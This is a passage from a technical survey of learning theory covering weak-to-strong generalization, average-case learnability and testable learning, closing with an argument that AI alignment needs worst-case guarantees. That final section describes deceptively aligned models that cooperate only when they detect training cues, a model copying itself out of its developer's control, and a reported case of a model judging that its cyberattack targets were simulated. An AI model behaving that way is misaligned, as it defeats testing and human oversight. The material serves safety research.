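In simulations, the student's gain almost exactly matched the misfit. Charikar and colleagues also trained students on the labels of eight weak models that predicted a chemical property of molecules. All eight students had errors above the theorem's bound. For the best student, the bound was 0.90 and the error was 1.07. A version of the theorem for finite data, where f may lie slightly outside V, adds error terms that allow for such excesses. The student with the lowest bound was still the most accurate, so the bound was useful for choosing between students.

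#### What happens without each premise

Convexity holds if training changes only a network's last linear layer. It generally fails if training changes all the weights, and then the rule closest to the teacher may be a bad one. Suppose the correct score is always 0, the teacher's score is always 0.6, and the student can learn only "always 0" or "always 1". The student picks "always 1" because it is closer to the teacher, so its squared error is 1, while the teacher's is 0.36. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) relaxes the convexity requirement by letting the student average k of its rules, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

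They also extend the theorem to *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for training classifiers. The student then has to minimise a reversed form of the usual Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Ordinary training averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities using the teacher's probabilities as weights, while the theorem requires using the student's. The theorem guarantees a lower loss, but the number of correct classifications may stay the same.

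If V doesn't contain the truth, we may not be able to infer anything about the gain from the misfit. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) give an example with three independent random signs u, z and v, each +1 or −1. The student can learn any weighted sum of u and z but can't use v. The teacher's score is 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z and the misfit is 1.

- If the correct score is u/2 + v, the teacher's squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25.
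- If the correct score is −u/2 − v, the teacher's squared error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25.

The inputs, the teacher's labels and the student's predictions are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from unlabelled data, however much we have, whether training on the teacher's labels helped. We can tell if we have correct labels to compare with the student's predictions.

Finally, if V contains the teacher's own rule g, the closest rule is g itself, so the misfit is zero and the student gains nothing. This makes it hard to explain the 2023 results in terms of misfit, because a model much larger than its supervisor can presumably represent most of the supervisor's mistakes.

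### Stopping before the student copies the teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student able to represent all of its teacher's mistakes can still improve on the teacher if training stops early. Each network has a fixed layer of random units and a layer of trained weights on top. The teacher has few units and the best possible weights for them. The student has vastly more units, starts with its trained weights at zero, and learns the teacher's scores by gradient descent.

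We can split the teacher's scores into patterns, each of which the student learns at its own speed λ. After training for time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern. Suppose the target consists of patterns with λ = 1, and most of the teacher's error lies in patterns with λ = 0.001. At t = 7, the student has learned 99.9% of the target patterns and 0.7% of the slow ones. By t = 10,000, it has learned over 99.99% of both and is effectively a copy of the teacher. Early stopping can't remove the teacher's errors in patterns the student learns quickly.

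The teacher's error, L, limits how far the student can improve. If the target is scaled so that E[f²] = 1, a predictor that always answers 0 has an error of 1. Medvedev and colleagues proved that, on this scale, the student's error is at least ¾L², whatever the stopping time. The student's error therefore can't fall below 0.03 when the teacher's is 0.2, or below about 0.61 when the teacher's is 0.9.

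Training a chain of students, each on the previous one's labels, doesn't escape a limit of this kind. A teacher with the best possible weights has E[g²] = 1 − L. Training from zero never makes a student's average squared score larger than that of the labels it learns from, so E[s²] ≤ 1 − L for every student in the chain. The triangle inequality then gives

E[(s − f)²] ≥ (1 − √(1 − L))² ≥ L²/4.

With L = 0.9, no student in the chain has an error below 0.47. Boosting has no such lower limit on error because its weak predictors learn from correct labels.

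The exponent 2 in the limit is attainable. Medvedev and colleagues found linear networks whose student error is proportional to L², up to logarithmic factors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) also obtained quadratic improvement with the same training procedure. The limit assumes an optimally trained teacher. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied teachers that aren't optimally trained and found cases where the student's error shrinks with more data at the best possible rate, even though the teacher's error doesn't shrink.

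#### Nearly random labels

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) studies a different model, with linear classifiers on Gaussian features, some of which have much higher variance than the rest. The correct label depends on one of these high-variance features, and the strong model's representation gives them more weight than the weak model's does. As the problem grows, the teacher's accuracy can approach 50% while the student's approaches 100%, even though the student could represent the teacher exactly. Each of the teacher's labels carries very little information about the correct one, but the student has many labels, and its representation keeps the teacher's errors from adding up along the feature that determines the correct label.

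The outcome depends on the number of weak labels. Suppose the teacher learned from n correct labels and the student has n² features, of which about √n are favoured. For one choice of the remaining parameters, the theorem implies that the student does no better than random guessing with n^1.05 weak labels but is nearly perfect with n^1.15. Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating the teacher once the labels far outnumber the features, but they did not prove this.

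Medvedev and colleagues' conclusion that a teacher barely better than chance can't produce a good student seems to contradict this, partly because the two papers measure error differently. If the correct score is always +1 or −1 and a student outputs 0.01 times the correct score, its squared error is 0.98, almost as bad as always answering 0. But the sign of its output is always right, so it classifies every email correctly.

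#### A Bayesian view of copying

A Bayesian learner faces the same problem of when to stop trusting the labels. A student might have only two hypotheses, the first that the labels follow the true rule with 5% random mistakes, and the second that they follow the teacher's exact rule, mistakes included. The student starts out a million times more confident in the first. After 100 labels, five of them wrong, the probability of the observed labels is 1 under the second hypothesis and 0.95^95 × 0.05^5, or about 1 in 420 million, under the first. The student now favours copying the teacher by about 420 to 1.

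If the student has no hypothesis that reproduces the teacher's mistakes, it treats them as noise. A student can have more hypotheses than its teacher and still have none that matches those mistakes, which may be why larger students don't simply copy their teachers. But as the student becomes more capable and the number of labels grows, it should eventually learn to copy the mistakes.

One remedy is to give weak labels less weight than real observations and to cap their total weight. If the 100 labels together count as only 20, they favour copying by a factor of about 53, far too little to overcome the initial odds of a million to one against it. The cap works like early stopping and likewise limits what the student can learn from correct labels. It also relies on the student's initial beliefs favouring the truth, which pretraining on human text gives less reason to expect for skills that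 people have never demonstrated.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts the earlier theories by the source of the student's advantage: greater capacity, stronger or different regularization (penalties on complicated rules), or early stopping. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), as Medvedev and colleagues describe it, the restriction is instead that the student can only learn rules that are robust to a few wrong labels among many correctly labelled neighbours. If a spam filter wrongly discards one newsletter in twenty from each sender, such a student can correct the errors by treating similar emails alike. It can't do this if the filter discards everything from one hospital, because the neighbouring emails are mislabelled too.

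### When finding the improvement is hard

The misfit theorem assumes that the student finds the rule closest to the teacher. For squared loss and a linear last layer, this is a least-squares problem, which computers solve quickly. For yes-or-no labels and halfspaces (word-weight filters), the difficulty depends on the teacher's mistakes, for example when the teacher is 95% accurate and the target is a halfspace.

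When the mistakes are random, each label is wrong with probability 5%, independently of the email. Efficient algorithms can then learn the target to any desired accuracy, so the student can recover the whole gap.

**Bounded mistakes.** The chance of a wrong label may vary from email to email but never exceeds a cap below one half, say 30%, so the correct label is always the more likely one. In 2019, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos gave an efficient algorithm that guarantees the student will disagree with the labels on at most slightly more than 30% of emails. This bound depends on the cap, so copying the teacher would give a better guarantee when the average chance of a wrong label is only 5%. In 2022, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues proved, assuming that learning with errors takes nearly exponential time, that no efficient algorithm can in general get below some constant fraction of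 the cap, even when wrong labels are extremely rare.

**Arbitrary mistakes.** The teacher may be wrong on any 5% of the mail, which makes this agnostic learning. By Daniely's theorem, an efficient learner may then be unable to beat a coin flip. Unlimited computing time wouldn't guarantee an improvement on the teacher either. The halfspace that best fits the labels disagrees with them on at most 5% of the mail, so it is only guaranteed to disagree with the target on at most 10%, twice the teacher's error rate.

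Real teachers are closest to the third case. A trained model that always gives the same answer to the same email is either right every time or wrong every time on that email, so its mistakes are neither random nor bounded. They may still look random to a student whose representation can't distinguish the affected emails from the rest. Burns and colleagues point out that mistakes that depend on the example are much harder to correct than uniform noise.

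No published theorem appears to prove directly that weak-to-strong generalization is computationally hard, and any link to Daniely's theorem is an inference. His result concerns learners that can't find any advantage, whereas a student that can run the teacher on new emails already has one and needs to improve on it. The hard labellings in his proof may also be unlike anything a trained teacher would produce, and extra structure in the mistakes can make a problem much easier, as it did for parity with paired errors.

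Pseudorandom functions give an artificial example in which a student could improve on its teacher, but no efficient student can find the improvement. Let the target be f_k for a secret key k, and let the teacher reverse the correct label on 40% of inputs, chosen by a second pseudorandom function with its own key, so that the teacher is 60% accurate. A student with unlimited time could try every key, find the one whose function agrees with 60% of the labels, and then label every input correctly. To an efficient student, both functions look like independent coin flips. If they were coin flips, the teacher's label for an input would be the only useful evidence about it, and the best possible accuracy would be 60%. An efficient student that did noticeably better could therefore distinguish the pseudorandom functions from random ones. But this teacher needs the secret key to produce its labels,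 so the example doesn't show whether weak models trained in the ordinary way cause the same difficulty.

The closest result for ordinary training covers only one algorithm, gradient descent that uses each example once. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study targets that depend on the input only through its position along one hidden direction. In d dimensions, a random starting point has a correlation of about 1/√d with that direction, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. Adapting an earlier impossibility result, they show that for some targets, the algorithm makes essentially no progress from such a start when the number of examples is proportional to d, even if every label is correct.

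Pretraining can put the student close enough to the hidden direction for the weak supervisor's labels to help, and the student then improves until the supervisor's bias stops it. Yao and colleagues proved this for starting points within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the target, depending on the network's activation function. In simulations, the student improved from as far as about 50 degrees away. They also tested hundreds of intermediate versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models, and found that students began to beat their supervisors only after enough pretraining. These results are weaker than a hardness theorem because another algorithm might still succeed without pretraining.

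### Mistakes the student can learn

Systematic mistakes don't contradict the misfit theorem, but they can leave it unable to guarantee any improvement. If the old filter marks every message from the hospital as spam and the student can represent "sent by the hospital", the student can copy that mistake exactly. Li and Cai compare two cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but differ in whether the student can represent their largest errors. The student's error is 3 when it can't represent them and 6 when it can. Someone who wanted to mislead the student would therefore choose errors it can represent. If the theorem's premises hold, the student's average error would be no worse than the teacher's, but it need not be any better.

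A student can be more accurate than its teacher on average and still do worse on some inputs. Suppose two equally common emails both have a correct score of 0, and the teacher scores them 0 and 1. A student that can only give every email the same score will answer 0.5. Its average squared error is 0.25 and the teacher's is 0.5, exactly as the misfit theorem predicts. But the student is wrong about the first email, which the teacher scored correctly.

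Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for new mistakes where the supervisor can't give reliable guidance. Their models assign a confidence between 0 and 1 to the reply that people preferred. With a threshold of 0.1, a "blind-spot" error is one where the strong model's confidence in that reply is below 0.4 while the weak model's is between 0.4 and 0.6. Osooli and colleagues call the fraction of the strong model's errors that are blind-spot errors *blind-spot deception*, although it doesn't measure whether the model is trying to deceive anyone. The fraction can also rise just because the model makes fewer errors of other kinds.

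They compared four training procedures, using supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for the weak and strong models, on two datasets of human preferences about chatbot replies. Of the statistics they examined, the variance of the strong model's scores was most strongly associated with blind-spot errors. They suggest using this variance as an early warning, though the association doesn't show that high variance causes the errors.

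Osooli and colleagues also derived a bound on the strong model's error that needs neither convexity nor a student class containing the truth:

student error ≤ (√(teacher error) + √misfit)².

With a teacher error of 0.20 and a misfit of 0.05, this bound gives 0.45, whereas the misfit theorem gives 0.15. More disagreement with the teacher weakens this bound. If the theorem's premises don't hold, a student that disagrees with its teacher may be correcting mistakes or adding new ones.

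Correct labels can help distinguish the two. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network on correctly labelled examples to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether each weak label is right. The student then trains only on the labels the network rates most likely to be right. Li and Cai show that choosing how much to rely on each of several supervisors may take relatively few correct labels, because the missing information depends on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student's representation. But people can't supply correct labels for tasks they can't judge at all, which Burns and colleagues expect to include some work by superhuman systems.

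## Average-case learning and the choice of distribution

Some of the hardness proofs above rely on emails that are unlikely to occur in practice. Daniely's theorem shows that there are emails and labels on which every efficient learner of word-weight filters fails, but real mail may look nothing like them. An average-case guarantee only has to cover typical mail, so it may be possible where a worst-case guarantee is not. To state one, we have to specify which targets and emails are typical.

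### Relaxing one requirement at a time

Theorists have weakened PAC learning's requirements on targets and distributions in several ways:

| Model | Targets | Distributions of examples |
|---|---|---|
| PAC | all | all |
| Samplable PAC | all | all that an efficient program can generate |
| Distributional PAC | most, and the same ones on every distribution | all |
| Heuristic PAC | most, but possibly different ones on each distribution | all |
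| Average-case prediction | most | one, fixed in advance |

Learning can require far fewer examples when we consider only distributions that an efficient program can generate. This restriction seems mild, because it is hard to imagine a real process that solves intractable problems to produce an email. *Samplability Makes Learning Easier* (Blanc, Koch et al., 2025) constructs a class that takes exponentially many examples to learn in the PAC model but only polynomially many under this restriction. The construction uses an *evasive set* H, a large set of strings that no efficient program can sample well. About the best such a program can do is memorize a few members of H and output those.

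In their class, every email outside H is legitimate, and the labels inside H can be anything. If the emails come uniformly from H, a learner has to see a large share of H before it can predict well. But if an efficient program generates the emails, nearly all of them are outside H or among a few members of H that keep recurring, and the learner can memorize the labels of those few.

Some rules in this class are too complicated for any small circuit to compute. For classes of small circuits, Blanc and colleagues prove a similar gap in running time by assuming that one-way functions exist and that some evasive set has an efficient membership test. The second assumption is a new conjecture that would itself imply P ≠ NP. They also show that, for some classes, polynomially many examples are enough when the program generating the mail has size s, but exponentially many are necessary once its size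 can reach about s·n·log s.

*Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* (Karchmer, 2023) still requires the learner to succeed under every distribution, but not on every target. This model, distributional PAC, differs from heuristic PAC in a way that matters for boosting. Suppose a weak learner succeeds on 90% of targets under each distribution. In heuristic PAC, the 10% it fails on can change with the distribution, so ten distributions can be enough for it to fail on every target at least once, and boosting may use hundreds of reweighted distributions. In distributional PAC, the learner succeeds on the same targets under every distribution, so boosting works for each of them.

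Karchmer's main example is a majority vote over threshold rules. These votes are hard to learn in the PAC model if certain lattice problems are hard. In the distributional model, Karchmer gives an efficient algorithm that learns them under any efficiently generated distribution of targets, provided that a vote of the same kind can compute the label from the target's description and the input. Without this condition, the earlier hardness proof yields a distribution of targets on which efficient learners can't get even a small advantage over random guessing.

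Choosing the target at random can also fail to make learning easier. *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1993), which introduced average-case prediction, shows this for parity with noise on uniformly random emails. Suppose each label records whether an email contains an odd number of words from an unknown set S, with some labels reversed by noise. We choose another set S′ at random and reverse the label of every email that contains an odd number of words from S′. The new labels follow the parity of the words that are in exactly one of the two sets, with the same noise as before. Whatever S is, this new parity is uniformly random, so a learner that succeeds on typical parities can predict it. Reversing its predictions on the emails with an odd number of words from S′ gives predictions for the original parity, so the worst parity is no harder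 to predict than a typical one.

### Typical targets and one-way functions

Average-case prediction relaxes both requirements, and Blum and colleagues showed that its difficulty is closely tied to cryptography. Suppose one efficient procedure picks the target at random and another generates the emails. Let F be the function that takes the random bits for both procedures and outputs m emails with their labels.

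F is easy to compute, so if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can invert it on typical outputs. Given m labelled emails, the algorithm finds random bits that would have produced them, and those bits determine a rule f′ that agrees with all m labels. f′ may not be the true target, but by the bound for finite sets of rules, a large enough sample makes it 99% likely that every rule agreeing with all the labels has an error of at most 1%. If the inversion also fails at most 1% of the time, f′ labels a fresh email correctly with probability at least 97%.

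If one-way functions do exist, so do pseudorandom functions, which efficient learners can't predict noticeably better than by guessing, even for typical keys. So for the class of small circuits, either efficient learners can reach high accuracy on typical targets no matter which efficient program generates the targets and emails, or some such program generates targets and emails on which they can't noticeably beat a coin flip.

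Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, extended this to agnostic learning. They compare two tasks that look very different:

- getting a small advantage on small circuits, when the emails are uniformly random, the distribution of targets is fixed beforehand and the learner can ask for labels on emails it chooses;
- coming as close as desired to the best rule, when the learner sees only random examples from an unknown source.

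In the average case, efficient weak learning and efficient strong learning are each possible exactly when one-way functions don't exist, so the two are equivalent even without a rule that fits the data. But the proof uses one-way functions as an intermediate step and concerns small circuits as a whole, so it doesn't show how to boost a weak learner for a particular class, such as halfspaces.

The 1993 result required the target to be chosen independently of the distribution of emails. Hirahara and Nanashima let the same secret information affect both. If the source of the data has s secret bits, their learner comes within ε of the best rule using on the order of s/ε² examples, which is optimal up to a constant factor. This holds even when no efficient program can compute the best rule. A worst-case version of this guarantee would be impossible, because there are functions that no efficient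 program can even approximate.

Their method predicts how a sequence of data will continue by imitating what random time-limited programs would output next. Imitation alone isn't enough for agnostic learning. Suppose a label is 1 with probability 2/3, whatever the email. A predictor that imitates the labels outputs 1 with probability 2/3, so it is right with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. Always answering 1 would be right with probability 2/3. The learner therefore draws many predictions for the same email and answers with the majority.

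### Heuristica and Pessiland

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. In 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, which differ in what is computationally hard. In two of them, NP contains hard problems but one-way functions don't exist. NP problems in *Heuristica* are hard in the worst case but easy on typical instances, while some in *Pessiland* are hard even on typical instances. Typical targets are learnable in both worlds.

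Hirahara and Nanashima (2021) proved that in Heuristica, efficient algorithms can agnostically learn every small circuit on every distribution that a small circuit can generate. The assumption that typical NP problems are easy thus gives a worst-case guarantee over targets.

The algorithm estimates how short a description of the emails can be, with and without their labels. Labels chosen by coin flip add about one bit per email. If a simple rule is right on 90% of the emails, the labels add about 0.47 bits each, plus the length of the rule. The algorithm can therefore tell whether the labels correlate with some simple rule, and this ability is known to be enough for agnostic learning.

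Hirahara and Nanashima also found an obstacle to extending this to all distributions. They designed a hypothetical subroutine that, if every program could call it, would make all of the polynomial hierarchy easy on average but leave PAC learning hard on uniform distributions over certain large sets. Their proof about Heuristica, like many others in complexity theory, remains valid when programs can call such subroutines. Any proof that covers all distributions would have to use a technique that doesn't remain valid when programs can call them.

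Heuristica may not be possible. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, study a version of the question for the whole polynomial hierarchy, which is also open. The best known result is that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then each has a worst-case algorithm that runs in time exponential in n/log n.

Goldberg and colleagues prove that removing the remaining gap is equivalent to showing that if one efficient algorithm for detecting compressible strings exists, then so does a more precise one. The first algorithm distinguishes strings that a short program prints in t steps from strings that no program of about that length prints even with polynomially more time. The second does the same when the longer time limit is only t plus a fixed polynomial in the string's length. Both algorithms must also handle programs that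 can call a solver for problems in the hierarchy.

Solomonoff (1964) also based prediction on compression, proposing to predict a sequence by giving more weight to continuations that a short program could produce. The method works for any sequence that a computer program generates, but no algorithm can compute the predictions exactly. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) gives an efficient counterpart, assuming that an efficient algorithm can roughly estimate the length of the shortest fast program for a string. This assumption holds in Heuristica.

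Their predictor works for every source that an efficient program can simulate. If the program has s bits, the predictor needs a sequence of about s/(ε²δ) symbols for its probabilities to be within ε of the true ones at all but a fraction δ of positions. For a 1,000-bit program with ε = δ = 0.1, that is about a million symbols, ignoring constants. This version needs the sequence length in advance, and its running time grows exponentially as δ shrinks. Another version avoids both drawbacks but learns more slowly.

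Hirahara and Nanashima also prove, without any assumption, that an efficient algorithm can predict the next bit of a sequence to any fixed accuracy exactly when efficient programs can compress the sequence well, one block at a time, using the earlier blocks. They construct a single algorithm that succeeds whenever any efficient predictor does, but it may be too slow to use in practice.

*A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) describes what would have to be true for Pessiland to exist, a world where NP is hard on average but there are no one-way functions. The conditions concern how hard it is to estimate the length of the shortest program that agrees with nearly all the labels in a set of examples. The number ℓ measures how much extra information a program would need to generate those examples. NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard to estimate the length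 to within a factor of roughly ℓ (more precisely, ℓ^(1−o(1))). One-way functions exist exactly when the estimate remains hard to within a factor of Cℓ, for some constant C.

Pessiland is therefore possible only if the task changes from hard to easy between these two nearly equal factors. This suggests Pessiland is unlikely, but Hirahara and Nanashima caution that they may still be far from ruling it out. Their hardness proof relies on an approximation result that is already nearly optimal under a standard assumption, so closing the gap will take new ideas.

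Most researchers believe that one-way functions exist. If they do, both worlds are ruled out and some classes are hard to learn even on average, so we need to know which targets are easy to learn and from which data.

### What gradient descent can learn on every distribution

The success of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, seems to depend heavily on the data. In *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, Karchmer and Malach (2025) prove that if gradient descent can learn every target in a class on every distribution of examples, then most of those targets must be fairly simple. For any way of drawing targets at random, a weighted sum of randomly chosen features can approximate the target with 99% probability. The number of features is at most polynomial in the number of training steps, the number of network weights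 and the precision of the gradients.

The proof uses boosting. Gradients computed to limited precision provide only the kind of averages that statistical queries provide. If such averages are enough to learn the class, a single random feature is likely to predict a typical target slightly better than chance. Since this holds on every distribution, boosting can combine many such features into an accurate predictor.

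For example, the theorem implies that gradient descent of this kind can't learn parities on every distribution, because weighted sums of a modest number of random features can't approximate typical parities. But it can learn them on some distributions. Karchmer and Malach point to earlier work in which parities were very hard for neural networks to learn on uniformly random inputs and much easier when each bit was biased towards one value.

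A short calculation shows why bias helps. In real mail, most words are absent from most emails. Write xᵢ = +1 if word i is absent and −1 if it is present, and suppose each word is independently absent from 90% of emails, so that the average of xᵢ is 0.8. Let S contain ten of 1,000 words, and let the label χ_S(x) be the product of those ten values. If word i is in S, then xᵢ cancels out of xᵢχ_S(x) and leaves a product of nine values, so

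E[(xᵢ − 0.8)χ_S(x)] = 0.8⁹ − 0.8 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.048.

If word i is not in S, this average is zero. With 20,000 emails, the typical error in estimating it is about 0.004, so a learner can pick out all ten words. On uniformly random emails, the 0.8 becomes 0 and the average is zero for every word, so the method cannot identify the words in S. Bias also helps much less when S is large, because the average for a word in S falls from 0.048 when S has ten words to about 10^(−10) when it has 100.

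If a neural network learns targets that random features can't approximate, its success must therefore depend on the distribution of examples, so a theory that explains it has to assume something about the data. The theorem doesn't show what that assumption should be, and it covers only training with limited-precision gradients averaged over sufficiently large batches.

### Average over what?

An average-case guarantee can mislead if its distribution doesn't match the data. Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, takes on the order of n log n steps on a randomly ordered list of n items, but its basic version takes on the order of n² steps on a sorted list. For a million items, that is roughly 20 million steps versus a trillion. Li and Vitányi (1992) point out in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* that lists in practice are often sorted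 or nearly sorted.

We could try to avoid this problem with a distribution that covers every plausible source of data. One such distribution is Solomonoff's *universal distribution* m, which gives a string x a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. For every computable distribution P there is a constant c such that m(x) ≥ P(x)/c for every x, so a string that is likely under P can't be too unlikely under m.

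Li and Vitányi proved that under m, the average running time of any algorithm that always halts is of the same order as its worst-case running time. For each length n, a program can run the algorithm on all n-bit inputs and find the slowest one, xₙ. Let P be the distribution that moves all of m's probability for n-bit strings onto xₙ. The inequality above also holds for this P, so m gives xₙ at least a fraction 1/c of its total probability for n-bit strings. If the algorithm takes T(n) steps on xₙ, its average running time on n-bit inputs is at least T(n)/c.

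According to a theorem in the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, an efficient heuristic that errs on at most a 1/n³ share of n-bit inputs, weighted by m, can also be turned into an efficient algorithm that is always right. If the problem is decidable and the heuristic errs on some n-bit input, we can describe the first such input by giving n and a fixed program that searches for it. Because this description is short, m assigns the input a probability of at least about 1/(n log² n), which exceeds the 1/n³ limit for large n. The heuristic can therefore err at only finitely many input lengths, and a table of answers can correct those errors.

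These results weaken the case for averaging less in practice than in theory. The constant c can be as large as 2 to the power of the length of the program that describes P, so with a 100-bit program, the average could be about 10^30 times smaller than the worst case. Finding xₙ by trying every input also takes exponential time, so an efficient source of data may never produce it. The survey gives the theorem as a reason to study restricted classes of distributions, such as those that efficient programs can generate.

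Under that restriction, average-case guarantees can again be weaker than worst-case ones. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) describes a result of Antunes and Fortnow about *computational depth*, which measures how much longer the shortest program that prints a string becomes if the program must be fast. Under a strong assumption about removing randomness from algorithms, a problem is easy on average for every efficiently generated distribution exactly when some algorithm solves it on every input in time exponential in the input's depth, up to a polynomial factor. A later version of the result does not need this assumption.

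Deep strings are rare in practice if efficient processes generate the data. Hirahara and Nanashima's 2023 paper contains a bound on the probability that such a process produces a string of depth more than k. Ignoring a constant factor, the bound is t·2^(−k), where t is the time limit used to define depth. If t is a million steps, the probability of a depth above 50 is at most about one in a billion. But t has to be polynomially larger than the running time of the process, so the bound doesn't apply to an attacker who can compute for much longer than t.

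### Learners that test their data

We can also have the algorithm check whether the data suit its guarantee. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) notes that when a learner's assumption about the data fails, its behaviour is completely undefined. It may still output a filter, with nothing to indicate that the guarantee has lapsed. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed pairing the learner with a tester that can refuse the data. The pair must meet two conditions:

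- On any data, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by more than ε.
- If the examples come from the assumed distribution, the tester probably accepts.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan test only what the learner needs, so their tester doesn't have to establish that the assumption is true. No finite sample could show that data are even approximately Gaussian in the strict sense that all events have nearly the right probability. Checking that 100-bit emails are uniformly random in the same sense, to within 0.1, takes on the order of 10^17 examples.

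For halfspaces on Gaussian data, the tester compares the data's low-degree *moments* (averages of products of a few coordinates) with those of a Gaussian. If the moments are close enough, every halfspace has a low-degree polynomial that approximates it well on the data, and the learner can find a good predictor by fitting such a polynomial. With 100 coordinates, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree four, so the test is feasible for low degrees.

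The pair's running time is n to a power of roughly 1/ε⁴. Follow-up work reduced the power to about 1/ε², matching the best known learner without a test. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) credits much of the field's success to this combination of moment tests and polynomial fitting. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) gave the first versions whose running time is polynomial in every parameter. Known hardness results rule out polynomial time for arbitrary noise when the error must be within ε of the best halfspace's, so these faster versions need milder noise or a looser error bound.

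For other classes, the test can take far longer than the learning. A rule is monotone if adding a word to an email never changes the verdict from spam to legitimate. On uniformly random emails, a known algorithm learns monotone rules to any fixed accuracy in time about 2^(√n), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester-learner pair for this task needs time exponential in n, so no general method can add a fast test to every learner. For n = 400, ignoring constants, the known algorithm takes roughly a million steps, while a tester-learner pair needs roughly 10^120.

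A user also may not get a filter. The tester must accept data from the assumed distribution but may reject anything else, and real mail is neither Gaussian nor uniformly random. When it accepts, the guarantee still covers only average error on mail from the same source, as in PAC learning. Researchers have since developed tests for later changes in the mail and for assumptions about label noise. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) argues for extending the idea so that algorithms of all kinds check their own assumptions.

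Testable learning still needs a reference distribution, or a property of distributions, chosen in advance. In *Relatively Smart*, Dughmi and Pour (2026) instead judge a learner separately on each distribution of emails. An earlier goal, *smart learning*, was for a single learner to do about as well on every distribution as a learner designed for it. This is impossible in general because, for some classes, every distribution in a certain family is easy for a learner that knows it, but any learner without that knowledge does little better than random guessing on at least one of them.

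Dughmi and Pour trace the failure to distributions that look the same in a sample of unlabelled emails but require different learners. A learner designed for one of them may do badly on another, and its user cannot tell from the emails which distribution applies. They therefore compare a learner only with error rates that someone could certify from unlabelled emails. The certificate may be designed for one distribution, but on average it must not understate the specialized learner's error on any distribution.

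A *relatively smart* learner comes close to the best certifiable error rate on every distribution. Dughmi and Pour show that a standard algorithm achieves this with roughly the square of the number of labelled examples that a certified specialist needs. Its error is at most a constant multiple of the best certifiable rate, plus a small allowance. If the specialist needs 1,000 labelled emails, the general learner may need about a million, ignoring constants. Dughmi and Pour also prove that no learner can avoid a nearly quadratic increase in general. These results assume that some rule in the class labels every email correctly, and they concern the amount of data, not computing time.

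Ruling out some distributions in advance can make relatively smart learning harder. A certificate then has to be valid on fewer distributions, so it can guarantee a lower error, which the learner has to match. For some restricted families of distributions, no relatively smart learner exists, even though one exists when every distribution is allowed.

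## The argument that alignment needs worst-case guarantees

A tester can warn a user that a learner's guarantee has lapsed, but a guarantee that still holds covers only average error. Some alignment researchers argue that this is not enough for a powerful AI system. Their argument has four premises:

1. A learning guarantee leaves a failure rate ε on a stated distribution.
2. The situations that a system meets in deployment follow a different distribution.
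3. A capable misaligned model, or an attacker, could choose where the failures fall.
4. One failure can be catastrophic.

If all four are true, even a very small ε doesn't give high assurance of safety. The system would need a guarantee that rules out catastrophic failure on every input.

The first and third premises come from the 2025 research agenda of AISI's alignment team, and the other two come from AISI's learning theory agenda. According to the learning theory agenda, errors in deployment will come partly from the shift away from the training distribution, and one error could cause great harm in fields such as medicine and law. In automated AI research, one error might let a model copy itself out of its developer's control.

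*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) discusses one way the second and third premises could both be true. A *deceptively aligned* model has learned to cooperate when subtle cues suggest it is in training, and stops cooperating when those cues are missing. Its failures would be rare during training but could be common afterwards.

### How small the failure rate would have to be

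Even a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day if people use a system a billion times a day. The rate would have to be below one in 365 billion for the expected number of failures to be less than one a year.

Testing can't easily establish such rates. If the true failure rate is ε or more, the chance that m independent tests all succeed is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). This bound falls to 5% when m is (ln 20)/ε, or about 3/ε. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million tests with no failures. For one in 365 billion, it takes about 1.1 trillion tests, equal to about three years of use at a billion uses a day. If one test fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7/ε. Someone also has to be able to tell whether each test failed.

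The calculation assumes that the tests resemble deployment, but a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) followed an attempted cyberattack on real people during one of AISI's tests. It found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated as part of the test.

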